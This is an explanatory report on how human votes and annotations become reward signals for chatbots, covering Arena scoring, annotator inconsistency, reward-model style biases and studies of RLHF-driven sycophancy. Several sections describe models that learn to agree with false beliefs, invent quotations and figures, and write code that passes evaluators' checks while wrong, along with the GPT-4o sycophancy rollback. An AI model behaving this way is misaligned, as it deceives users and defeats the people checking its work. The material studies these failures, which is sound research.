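A chat product can also collect comparisons while people are using it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a system that shows users two models' answers side by side during a conversation. The interface then encourages them to continue with the one they preferred, though they can refuse. One conversation may include several comparisons.

These users need the answer for something, so they have reason to care whether it is right, but also to choose quickly and carry on. Scale AI adjusts its scores for length, formatting and loading time, since users may prefer an answer just because it arrived sooner. These adjustments don't involve checking facts. Many products also collect thumbs up or down on single answers, without comparing them to others.

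### From votes to scores

Arena and Scale AI both use the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into scores, and so do most developers of reward models. It gives each competitor a score, s, and predicts how often A will beat B:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

The predicted chance that A wins depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when A leads by 2. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Leaderboards score AI models this way, and reward models score individual answers. A reward model uses a neural network to calculate each score from the answer's text, so it can also score answers that nobody has voted on.

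Suppose one model answers a question correctly and another gives a wrong answer that is more pleasant to read. Voters who notice the error choose the correct answer 90% of the time, and those who miss it choose it 35% of the time. If 40% of voters notice, the correct answer gets 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.35, or 57% of the votes. Its lead in score is the natural logarithm of 57 ÷ 43, or 0.28.

| Voters who notice the error | Votes for the correct answer | Correct answer's lead |
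| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 20% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 27% | 50% | about 0 |
| 40% | 57% | 0.28 |
| 70% | 74% | 1.02 |
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

If fewer than about 27% of voters notice the error, the wrong answer gets the higher score. Collecting more votes only makes the scores more precise. If 20% of a million voters noticed the error, the wrong answer would still lead by 0.16.

The wrong answer wins only if many voters miss the error and those voters also prefer the wrong answer. If the voters who missed the error were evenly split, the correct answer would get 58% of the votes even if only 20% of voters noticed the error. If the wrong answer kept its appeal, about 42% would have to notice the error to produce the same result. Making the two answers equally pleasant to read can therefore help the correct answer as much as doubling the share of voters who notice the error.

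The formula also assumes that one score per competitor is enough to predict the result of any pairing. If A beats B two to one and B beats C three to one, A must beat C six to one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, so a predicted win rate of 70% would actually be about 76%. Voters may be comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the correction matters mainly to developers who want to know how much a new version improves on the old one.

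### Comparing votes with fact-checked judgements

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of Arena's votes on 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. Two "experts", both graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They checked facts with search engines and other sources, and spent three to five minutes on each pair. The table shows how often the judges agreed.

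| | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena users and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Arena users and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Users agreed with the experts 72.8% to 83.1% of the time. Chiang and colleagues say the experts disagreed with each other mostly on questions with no right answer. They attribute the additional disagreement between users and experts mainly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This additional disagreement appears mostly in the comparisons with Llama 2. In those with GPT-3.5, users agreed with one of the experts more often than the experts agreed with each other.

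The agreement rates are high partly because both groups usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo. Users favoured it 76% to 81% of the time and experts 83% to 89%. If they had picked it at those rates without reading the answers, a user and an expert would have agreed about 67% to 75% of the time, ignoring ties. The study shows that users generally recognised the stronger model, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they could spot an error in a particular pair.

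Users' votes also showed a smaller gap between the models than the experts' votes did. GPT-4 Turbo's Bradley-Terry score was 1.46 higher than Llama 2's when calculated from users' votes, and 2.13 and 1.89 higher when calculated from the two experts' votes. If the difference arose because users missed errors, those errors narrowed the gap but didn't change which model came first. Missed errors could change the order of two models that are closer in quality.

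### Whether people would choose the same answer again

People don't always agree with their own earlier choices. Three days after the task in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 of the answer pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with 74% agreement when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The samples are small, and the choice was largely about how personal an answer should be, a question with no correct answer.

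Ghafouri and colleagues also checked whether people rated consistently in two existing datasets that used 100-point scales. In PRISM people rated AI responses, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers compared each person's ratings of near-identical items and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help.

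In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, so the inconsistencies didn't simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues don't show that removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

Most of these ratings concern values, harm or small talk. An annotator who checks a fact, such as a date, should reach the same verdict twice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their results therefore don't give an error rate for factual comparisons, but they suggest that a dataset can contain many votes that reflect neither correctness nor a lasting preference.

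Careful annotators can also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear criteria and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Low agreement is therefore a poor way to identify careless annotators on such questions.

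### What unnoticed swaps say about votes

In Wu's experiment, annotators missed 91% of the secret swaps, which suggests that many preferences are weak. Of the 50 annotators, 39 missed all four swaps they saw. In 21% of all swaps, the annotator's explanation drew on the text of the answer they had originally rejected. In another 35%, it still matched their original choice. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to match to either answer.

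The 91% isn't an error rate for preference data, because Wu swapped the answers after people had voted, and an ordinary annotation system would have recorded the original vote. The page that asked for an explanation showed only one answer, so participants had to remember the other. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic that researchers often use to train reward models. Participants agreed with its existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is a more direct sign of unreliable votes than the 91%.

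Wu then tested how much bad labels matter by randomly reversing some of the labels in 160,800 pairs from the same dataset and training reward models on those pairs. The table shows the effect on the smaller of two models. Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the answer the original annotators preferred, in test pairs whose labels Wu hadn't altered.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
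| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 | all |

Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged by moderate label corruption, which is fair when 10% of labels are corrupted but less so at 30%. The model trained on the original labels was only about 67% accurate, so the 4.5-point loss at 30% corruption is about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

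The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster than accuracy did. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Some of this shrinkage follows from the formula. If 90% of clean votes favour an answer, its lead is 2.20. Reversing a random 20% of the votes reduces its share to 74% and its lead to 1.05. The answer is still ahead, so accuracy changes less than the gap.

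Missed errors can do more damage than random label reversals because they push votes in one direction. They can put the pleasant wrong answer in the example ahead, while random reversals can't do so until half of the labels are wrong. Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu argues that people are most likely to lose track of their preference in close cases, but the paper's direct evidence for this comes from tests on language models.

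To test the effect on a model's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to select the best. As the share of reversed labels rose, the quality of the selected answers fell, and at 50% the selections were no better than random. The corrupted reward models still gave their selections higher scores when there were more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the test shows that the selected answers agreed less with annotators' preferences, but not whether they were less correct.

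Reversing some of the preference labels also made the reward models' scores depend more on answer length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

### The dispute over public voting

In one of the harshest criticisms of Arena, Surge AI argues that voters skim for two seconds and reward length, bold text and emojis. It reviewed 500 votes and reports disagreeing with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the voter could have caught the error with a little arithmetic.

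Examples like this show that Arena users sometimes choose clearly wrong answers, but the 52% figure is hard to interpret. Surge AI doesn't say how it picked the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties, and it gives no data to support the two-second figure. It presents the result as "52% Wrong", although a reviewer can disagree with a vote even when the chosen answer has no factual error. The fact-checking experts in Arena's own study disagreed with users in only 17% to 27% of cases, and with each other in 10% to 21%. Surge AI sells human annotation, so it has a commercial interest in claiming that free public votes are worthless.

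Careless votes can affect rankings. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in an Arena dataset with random ones, two of the three models they tracked moved by five places, one up and one down. All three appeared in relatively few comparisons, which makes a model's rank easier to shift. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless.

Arena, by contrast, says that its voters vote out of genuine interest, are under no pressure to vote when unsure, and include experts whom labelling firms can't hire. People who write their own prompts can choose subjects they know. In the conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked, an expert in Italian comics caught a model inventing something after repeatedly challenging it, but this example doesn't show how many voters do the same.

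### Adjusting for style

Arena has also changed how it calculates scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced "style control" in 2024, which adds terms for presentation to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Each z measures the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists). For length, z is the difference divided by the two answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. Each g is the weight of a feature. The computer estimates the weights and the models' scores together from the votes. The leaderboard then ranks models by s alone, as if their answers had the same style.

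Suppose model A writes 600-token answers, model B writes 200-token answers, and A wins 57% of the time, which is a lead of 0.28 in log-odds. The difference in length divided by the total length is 400 ÷ 800, or 0.5. If length has a weight of 1, it adds 0.5 to A's log-odds of winning. Style control subtracts that 0.5, which puts A 0.22 behind B, and the formula predicts that A would win about 45% of the time if their answers were equally long.

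Length mattered most. After the adjustment, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that length and quality can go together, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step. In such cases, the adjustment may remove credit that an answer deserves. It also doesn't account for correctness, so a right and a wrong answer with the same length and layout are adjusted in the same way. The four original features don't include an assertive tone, which can also make errors harder to notice.

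### Expert prompts, open methods and fact-checking

Arena Expert, an analysis Arena (2026) published in December 2025, compares how models perform on "general" and "expert" prompts. These labels describe the prompts, not the voters' qualifications. Someone who asks a specialist question probably knows more about the subject than a random visitor, but may be asking because they don't know the answer.

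That month, Arena also released the software that calculates its rankings, and in April 2026 it released the full history of its leaderboards. Outsiders can now check the calculations, but not whether voters noticed errors. Arena has also answered criticism of private testing, which lets developers try out unreleased models on the site. *Our Response* puts the resulting advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive. On Arena's scale, an 11-point lead predicts a win rate of just under 52%.

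In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that includes factual accuracy, its most direct response to the problem of missed errors. Arena conceded that votes may not always reflect accuracy, because checking claims by hand is slow. AI search agents check claims from a random sample of comparisons and estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The model whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins the factual comparison, and a model that makes no checkable claims is not penalized. The combined ranking weights these results at 25% and users' votes at 75%.

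The audit covered more than two million claims. In Arena's main text category, 76% of comparisons had at least one checkable claim, and about 87% of the claims were true. Only 12 of the 50 conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined had a checkable claim, so factual accuracy may be relevant to many more votes than their sample suggests.

Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between popularity and factual accuracy. Anthropic's models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate. A high place on the standard leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model gets its facts right. The correlation doesn't show that voters usually picked the less accurate answer, and they could have had other good reasons for their choices.

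The new ranking averages over claims, so an answer with one dangerous error in ten claims can score higher than one with two trivial errors in ten. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the fact-checking "very pedantic" and warns that it may not match what people find useful. That is one reason for the 25% weight, since a model could get a perfect accuracy score by making no claims.

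### Rising standards

The meaning of a vote can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models that stayed the same throughout. The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

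The change came from both returning voters and newcomers. Returning voters became harsher by about 1.9 points a month, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers had been. The rise remained after Chen and colleagues accounted for prompt type and changes to the website.

Voters may have come to expect more as other models improved, or they may have read more closely and noticed more flaws. It isn't possible to tell which from the votes. But if people had become much better at spotting errors, the stronger model would probably have won a larger share of the votes that favoured one answer, and in 2024 its share stayed at about two thirds.

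This shift has little effect on a leaderboard, which depends on how models compare with each other. It matters more to a developer who trains a model on labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", because an answer that passed in 2023 might have failed a year later. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the comparisons and using them to measure the shift. When they tried this on 18 models, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Their data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether voters have become even harsher since then.

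## What models learn from annotators' preferences

When developers train a chatbot on people's preferences, those preferences pass first into the reward model and then into the language model. A tendency that only slightly affects annotators' choices can grow stronger at either step.

### Surface features that reward models exaggerate

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people on five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used a language model to write two versions of an answer to each, differing mainly in that feature. In one pair, the plain answer was that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the jargon version was that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair by majority vote.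 Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored the same pairs.

The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random choice. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. On average, the reward models favoured the five features, which people mildly disliked. The average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

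To find out where this came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data. When only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, while the trained reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of test pairs. People in the test mostly liked lists too, so the models' preference did little harm. The exaggeration is clearer with jargon, because annotators had chosen the answer with jargon just 54.4% of the time when only one contained it, yet the reward models favored jargon much more than people in the test did.

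One possible explanation is that technical terms often appear in answers that are better for other reasons. Annotators may have chosen those answers for their content, but a reward model that can't assess the quality of the content can still learn to score answers higher for using technical terms. Such a shortcut would fail on the test pairs, which added jargon without adding content.

The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. But three general-purpose chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, which matters to developers who replace annotators with AI.

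The researchers also tried to fix the reward models by rewriting rejected answers to add one of the features, then training the models to score these versions below the answers that annotators had chosen. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements on vagueness and jargon. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the reward models hadn't favoured either too much before the fix. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with any of these reward models, so their results don't show how much the exaggeration, or the fix, would change a chatbot's answers.

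Vagueness is related to correctness, although correctness is not one of the five features. A vague answer contains fewer claims that an annotator could identify as false, so a model trained on a preference for vagueness could learn to avoid detectable errors by saying less.

### Whether annotators reward agreement

Researchers had suspected for some time that human feedback encourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in the preference data. Their paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, is the usual source for the claim that human preferences favour agreement.

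"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) showed that five AI assistants were sycophantic. When a user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers then had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model used a weighted sum of these features to estimate the chance that annotators would prefer an answer. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices left out of its training data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

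Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred, though not always the best. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. How well this analysis separates the effects of agreement and truth depends on how well GPT-4 could recognise which answer was true.

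Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user's mistake to answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 gave the agreeing answer a higher score 95% of the time when the correction had no explanation. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

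The test was unusually demanding because the researchers told a model to write persuasive answers that agreed with the user and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts, while the crowd workers had no internet access. The 95% also partly comes from comparing a well-argued answer with one that gave no argument, so some of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for explanations, which people find convincing even when the answer is wrong.

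In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished agreeing with a user who is right, which is helpful, from agreeing with one who is wrong. Earlier work had not made this distinction. They had a language model judge whether the user's claim was sound and how far each answer agreed with it. Its judgements matched human ones on about 92% of test items. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries.

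Preferred answers were only modestly more agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often large where agreement was warranted, at more than 14 points for sound factual claims in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The largest exception was a gap of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena when users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims. For those claims in Community Alignment, the preferred answer was slightly more often the less agreeable one.

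Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple view that annotators generally prefer flattery. Answers that agreed with something they should have challenged gained a net advantage of only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

Those small numbers are less reassuring than they look, because in at least 80% of pairs either both answers agreed wrongly or neither did, and a reward model can't learn to avoid unwarranted agreement from such pairs. The table shows which kind of answer won when only one of the two agreed wrongly, calculated from the paper's percentages.

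| Answer's share of wins when the two differed | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The more agreeable answer | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| The answer that wrongly agreed | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| The answer that wrongly challenged the user | 41% | 26% | 39% |

Annotators tended to reject answers that challenged a sound claim, but not answers that accepted an unsound one. If they had noticed unwarranted agreement and cared about it, the second row would be well below 50%. One likely reason is that people can easily see when a chatbot contradicts something they know to be true, but have no reason to object when it confirms a false belief they hold. The answers in each pair also differed in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of agreement.

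### How a small tilt grows in training

A 55% share of wins sounds too small to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a tilt makes a trained model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief and divide the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Light training makes agreement more common if

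average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers > 0

The averages cover the answers the model would have written before training, weighted by how likely it was to write each one. The rule is intuitive, since training makes high-scoring answers more common. The less obvious part is how far a small difference can go. If every agreeing answer has one score and every correcting answer another, their result simplifies to

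new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

Here β measures how strongly training favours reward over keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training. If annotators choose the agreeing answer in 55% of pairs, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a reward lead of 0.20. The table shows the results at several invented values of β, including the results if annotators instead choose the other answer in 55% of pairs.

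| Training pressure (β) | Annotators choose agreement 55% of the time | Annotators choose agreement 45% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | under 1% |

When training is strong enough, the direction of the tilt therefore matters more than its size. The formula also shows that if the original model never agrees with the false belief, its odds of agreeing stay at zero however strong the training is.

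Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to annotators' preferences. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they take the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer, then average these log-odds across pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices, the reward gap is positive exactly when this average is positive.

The average can be negative even when annotators prefer most of the agreeing answers to the correction, because lopsided results get more weight. For example, annotators might compare one correction with ten equally likely agreeing answers. They choose each of nine answers over the correction 55% of the time, but choose the tenth, which contains an absurd error, only 5% of the time. The average log-odds are (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) ÷ 10, or about −0.11, so light training makes agreement rarer.

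Stronger training has the opposite effect in this example. The model soon stops writing the absurd answer, leaving the nine answers that annotators slightly prefer to the truth. Shapira and colleagues warn that the average can predict the wrong direction of change under strong training, when the highest-scoring answers matter most. Annotators who catch only glaring errors could therefore make a model look more accurate at first while training it towards errors they miss.

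The researchers tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user higher than correction. They used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an unjustified objection, and had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and more truthful on the others.

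This confirms that the reward gap predicts the direction of change, but the experiment didn't measure annotators' choices on the same prompts, so it doesn't show that their bias produced the gap. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect training. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for answers that agree with the user by just enough to stop agreement from rising. This would require a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement, and they haven't tested the method in training.

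The mixture of prompts may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with the reward model behind Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training had contributed.

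Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model using an AI judge instead of annotators. The scoring instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, and the researchers compared the model with versions trained to do the opposite. The difference in unwarranted agreement was 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps, 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. It was still growing, but it remained modest even though the researchers had deliberately chosen 20 values likely to encourage agreement.

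### Whether training on approval makes errors harder to spot

Sycophancy concerns what a model says when the user already holds a view. A model could also learn to make wrong answers look right whether or not the user holds one. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared people's judgements of two small models before and after reinforcement learning.

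In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, and a correct decision earned them $3 instead of $1.50. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

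The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that evaluators usually relied on a few simple tests. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched one another.

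Correctness barely changed after training, but evaluators approved more of the answers. The false acceptance rates in the table come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
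| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, false acceptance rose by about 24 points on reading and 18 on programming. With one of the reading models, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. Evaluators were not putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

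The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by defending one option and then switching to the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more relevant. For a question about open-access journals, it made up quotations with precise economic figures, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. People catch contradictions more easily than other errors, so removing them would make the remaining errors harder to notice.

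The programs changed in a similar way. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of the evaluator's tests and were harder to read. In one case, the evaluator caught the error in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

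Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether each answer was correct. Correctness improved, and these models misled evaluators much less often than those trained on the substitutes for human approval. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the choice of reward seems to have mattered.

### The missing story

Wen and colleagues presented the effect as arising under ordinary training. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on the work, but when they examined its code they found reasons to doubt that it does, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026).

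The first problem was that the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument but not the story, so it could not check the argument against the text. The second was that the training program cut the stories off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient.

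The model being trained therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so arguing more persuasively was almost the only way to earn a higher reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with rewards based on Arena votes, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. Their trained models also gave the same letter, always A or always B, on about 98% of questions, as one might expect from a model that can only guess.

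They then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

To check whether the newer model explained the difference, the researchers kept it but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the story. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the fall in the original experiment depended partly on other details, such as the older model.

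Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the two reading setups. They didn't rerun the other one or the programming setup, and they had no human evaluators. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, which limited how many variations they could try.

Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were deliberate. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate weak supervision by people who don't have time to check every argument against a long text. They added that training programs commonly cut off long texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They still describe the effect as unintended.

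The reply is partly convincing about the reward model, since few people could read 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, in three minutes. But the evaluators could at least search the passage for the relevant part, which the reward model could not do. The reply is less convincing about the model being trained. Evaluators' lack of time is no reason to withhold the story from the model that has to answer the question, and a developer who noticed the problem would normally fix it. The list of the models' inputs in the paper's appendix doesn't include the story, but the main text doesn't mention that the story was missing or shortened.

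### How much of the finding survives

The human results still hold. Evaluators who didn't know which version they were judging accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. But the re-examination changes the explanation. The reading experiment shows that a model can learn to persuade when it can't find the right answer and the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model can earn the same reward by answering correctly.

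Similar conditions could still occur in practice when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a hard question and an annotator with two minutes per pair can't check what it writes. The experiment is a reasonable warning about such questions, though nobody has measured how common they are in the data that companies use. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk. They note that optimising for approval has already produced misleading behaviour in real products, but the approval came from users' own feedback, as with an update to GPT-4o in 2025, rather than from paid annotators.

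The programming result has held up better, but mainly because nobody has rerun the experiment. The same code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, far fewer than in the reading task. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The reward came from two simple tests, not from a reward model that had learned from annotators. The experiment therefore shows that when training rewards passing the same kind of check that people use, wrong programs become better at passing it.

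No person judged the remaining wrong answers in the repaired reading experiment, so it is unclear whether they became more convincing. Even if they did, people might end up believing fewer wrong answers. Suppose the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, evaluators would accept wrong answers in about 24 of every 100 answers before training and 20 after it. With the original accuracy figures, the number would rise from about 22 to 35. A developer who tracked only approval would see it rise in both cases, and would need an independent check of correctness to tell them apart.

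## What models learn from users' live reactions

Developers can also train models on the reactions of people using a chatbot for their own purposes, such as a thumbs up, a heart or a complaint in the next message. This feedback costs little to collect, and users sometimes know things that neither an annotator nor the model does. But users can approve of a wrong answer, and they usually react before they could have discovered the error.

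### How live feedback differs from annotators' labels

An annotator judges answers to other people's questions, while a user has a stake in the answer and may like it because it brings good news. Users may also react before they can tell whether an answer is right. Someone who asks when a tax return is due may press thumbs up as soon as a clear date appears. If the date is wrong, they may not find out until a fine arrives months later, and the thumbs up stays in the data. Developers can give annotators sources and time to check facts, but normally nobody checks the facts in an answer before a user's reaction to it is used for training.

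Few users react to chatbot replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. The hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. Such data contain little information about which factual answers were right.

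Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict users' heart reactions and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, a rise from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages. Its helpfulness and safety scores fell, and too much training on hearts led to repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. It could give low scores to unwelcome corrections for the same reason.

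### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

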